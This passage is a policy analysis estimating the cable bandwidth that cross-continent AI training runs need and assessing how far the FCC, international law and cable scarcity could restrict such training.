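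### What a training run needs from a cable

Epoch AI's 10 GW design needs 6 Pbps between neighbouring sites. The FCC cites a TeleGeography estimate of 1,835 Tbps for the whole world's international internet bandwidth in 2025, less than a third of that single link. (The figure probably leaves out the private networks of companies such as Google, since TeleGeography counted about 6.4 Pbps of international capacity in use in 2024.)

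However, the 6 Pbps figure assumes that the chips wait while they exchange gradients. A developer that could keep the chips computing would have the whole step of 4.8 seconds to send the same 144 TB:

144 TB × 8 bits per byte ÷ 4.8 s = 240 Tbps

That is half of Anjana's design capacity. The sites would have to apply each gradient a little late, which could reduce the model's quality. Nobody has tested this at anything near that size.

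The table compares this run with smaller or less demanding ones, each split between two continents. The fragment method is the one DeepMind used. The DeepSeek-V3-sized run takes 10 seconds per step.

| Run | Bandwidth each way | Share of MAREA's 200 Tbps |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's model, chips wait for each exchange | 6 Pbps | 30 times its capacity |
| Epoch AI's model, exchange lasts the whole step | 240 Tbps | 1.2 times its capacity |
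| Epoch AI's model, one 4-bit fragment of 24 per step | 2.5 Tbps | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3's size, full exchange at every step | 1.1 Tbps | 0.5% |
| Core Automation's run | 25 Gbps | 0.01% |

Existing cables would therefore hinder conventional training between continents only for runs larger than any yet attempted. A run like DeepSeek-V3's could synchronize across the Atlantic at every step using a twentieth of the capacity of one MAREA fibre pair. Low-communication runs such as Core Automation's need far less.

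Scarcity also offers less protection each year. TeleGeography found that international bandwidth had grown by 24 percent a year over the four years to 2025. At that rate,

1,835 Tbps × 1.24^5.5 ≈ 6,000 Tbps

so the total would match Epoch AI's link in about five and a half years. TeleGeography also expects spending on new cables to rise from $2 billion a year to as much as $4 billion in the late 2020s, and the FCC's faster licensing is meant to encourage it.

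### What it would take to restrict training traffic

The FCC could try to go beyond scarcity and restrict training directly. The 1921 law allows it to withhold or revoke licences on national security grounds, and it believes it can add conditions to existing ones. A condition might forbid a company from synchronizing models over its own cables, or cap the capacity it uses between data centers. This would be a new use of the law, and companies that disputed the FCC's authority over terminal equipment would probably challenge it in court.

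The annual capacity reports would help enforce such a condition on the largest runs. Few companies could assemble 240 Tbps across an ocean, and the reports should show who holds that much. But those companies also need a lot of capacity to copy stored data, serve customers and move finished models. To tell whether they were using it for training, the FCC would have to rely on their own account of their traffic or put inspectors at the terminal equipment, where encryption could hide the content.

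A cap would restrict other users before it was low enough to stop smaller training runs. A limit of 10 Gbps per customer would not stop a 32-billion-parameter run that exchanged one fragment per step, but banks, cloud companies and broadcasters would have to apply for exemptions that a developer could exploit. A general reduction in capacity would be worse, because nearly all intercontinental communication would have to share what remained.

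International law also limits a country's control over cables. A coastal state decides which cables may enter its territorial sea, up to 12 nautical miles from the coast. Beyond that, the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea gives all countries the right to lay cables. The United States has not ratified the convention but accepts most of these rules as customary law. It can refuse a cable landing in Florida, but it cannot stop two other countries from connecting their data centers by a route that avoids American shores. The Asia Pacific Gateway cable, for example, already links China with Malaysia, where Chinese developers rent chips.

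Deliberately cutting a cable would be a hostile act against every country and company that used it, but the law does little to deter it. In October 2025 a Helsinki court dismissed the case against the officers of the *Eagle S* because the damage had happened outside Finland's territorial waters. According to *Deterring Cable Sabotage in the AI Era*, the US fine is $5,000 for wilfully breaking a cable and $500 for negligently breaking one, while New Zealand's penalty is $152,530.

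More than 90 cable systems connect the United States with the rest of the world (Trusty, 2026, *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty*), so a developer turned away from one could lease capacity on another or route its traffic through a third country. To isolate a rival's data centers, a government would need the cooperation of most of the countries where the cables land, and some of those countries profit from hosting both cables and data centers.

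Satellites could not replace the cables, but they could carry the traffic of a small low-communication run. A 32-billion-parameter run that sends 4-bit fragments at about 0.5 Gbps would need about 20 satellite terminals at each site if each terminal uploads 25 Mbps. The treaty draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could apply to such a run, depending on how long it lasted, but a limit on submarine cables would not affect it.
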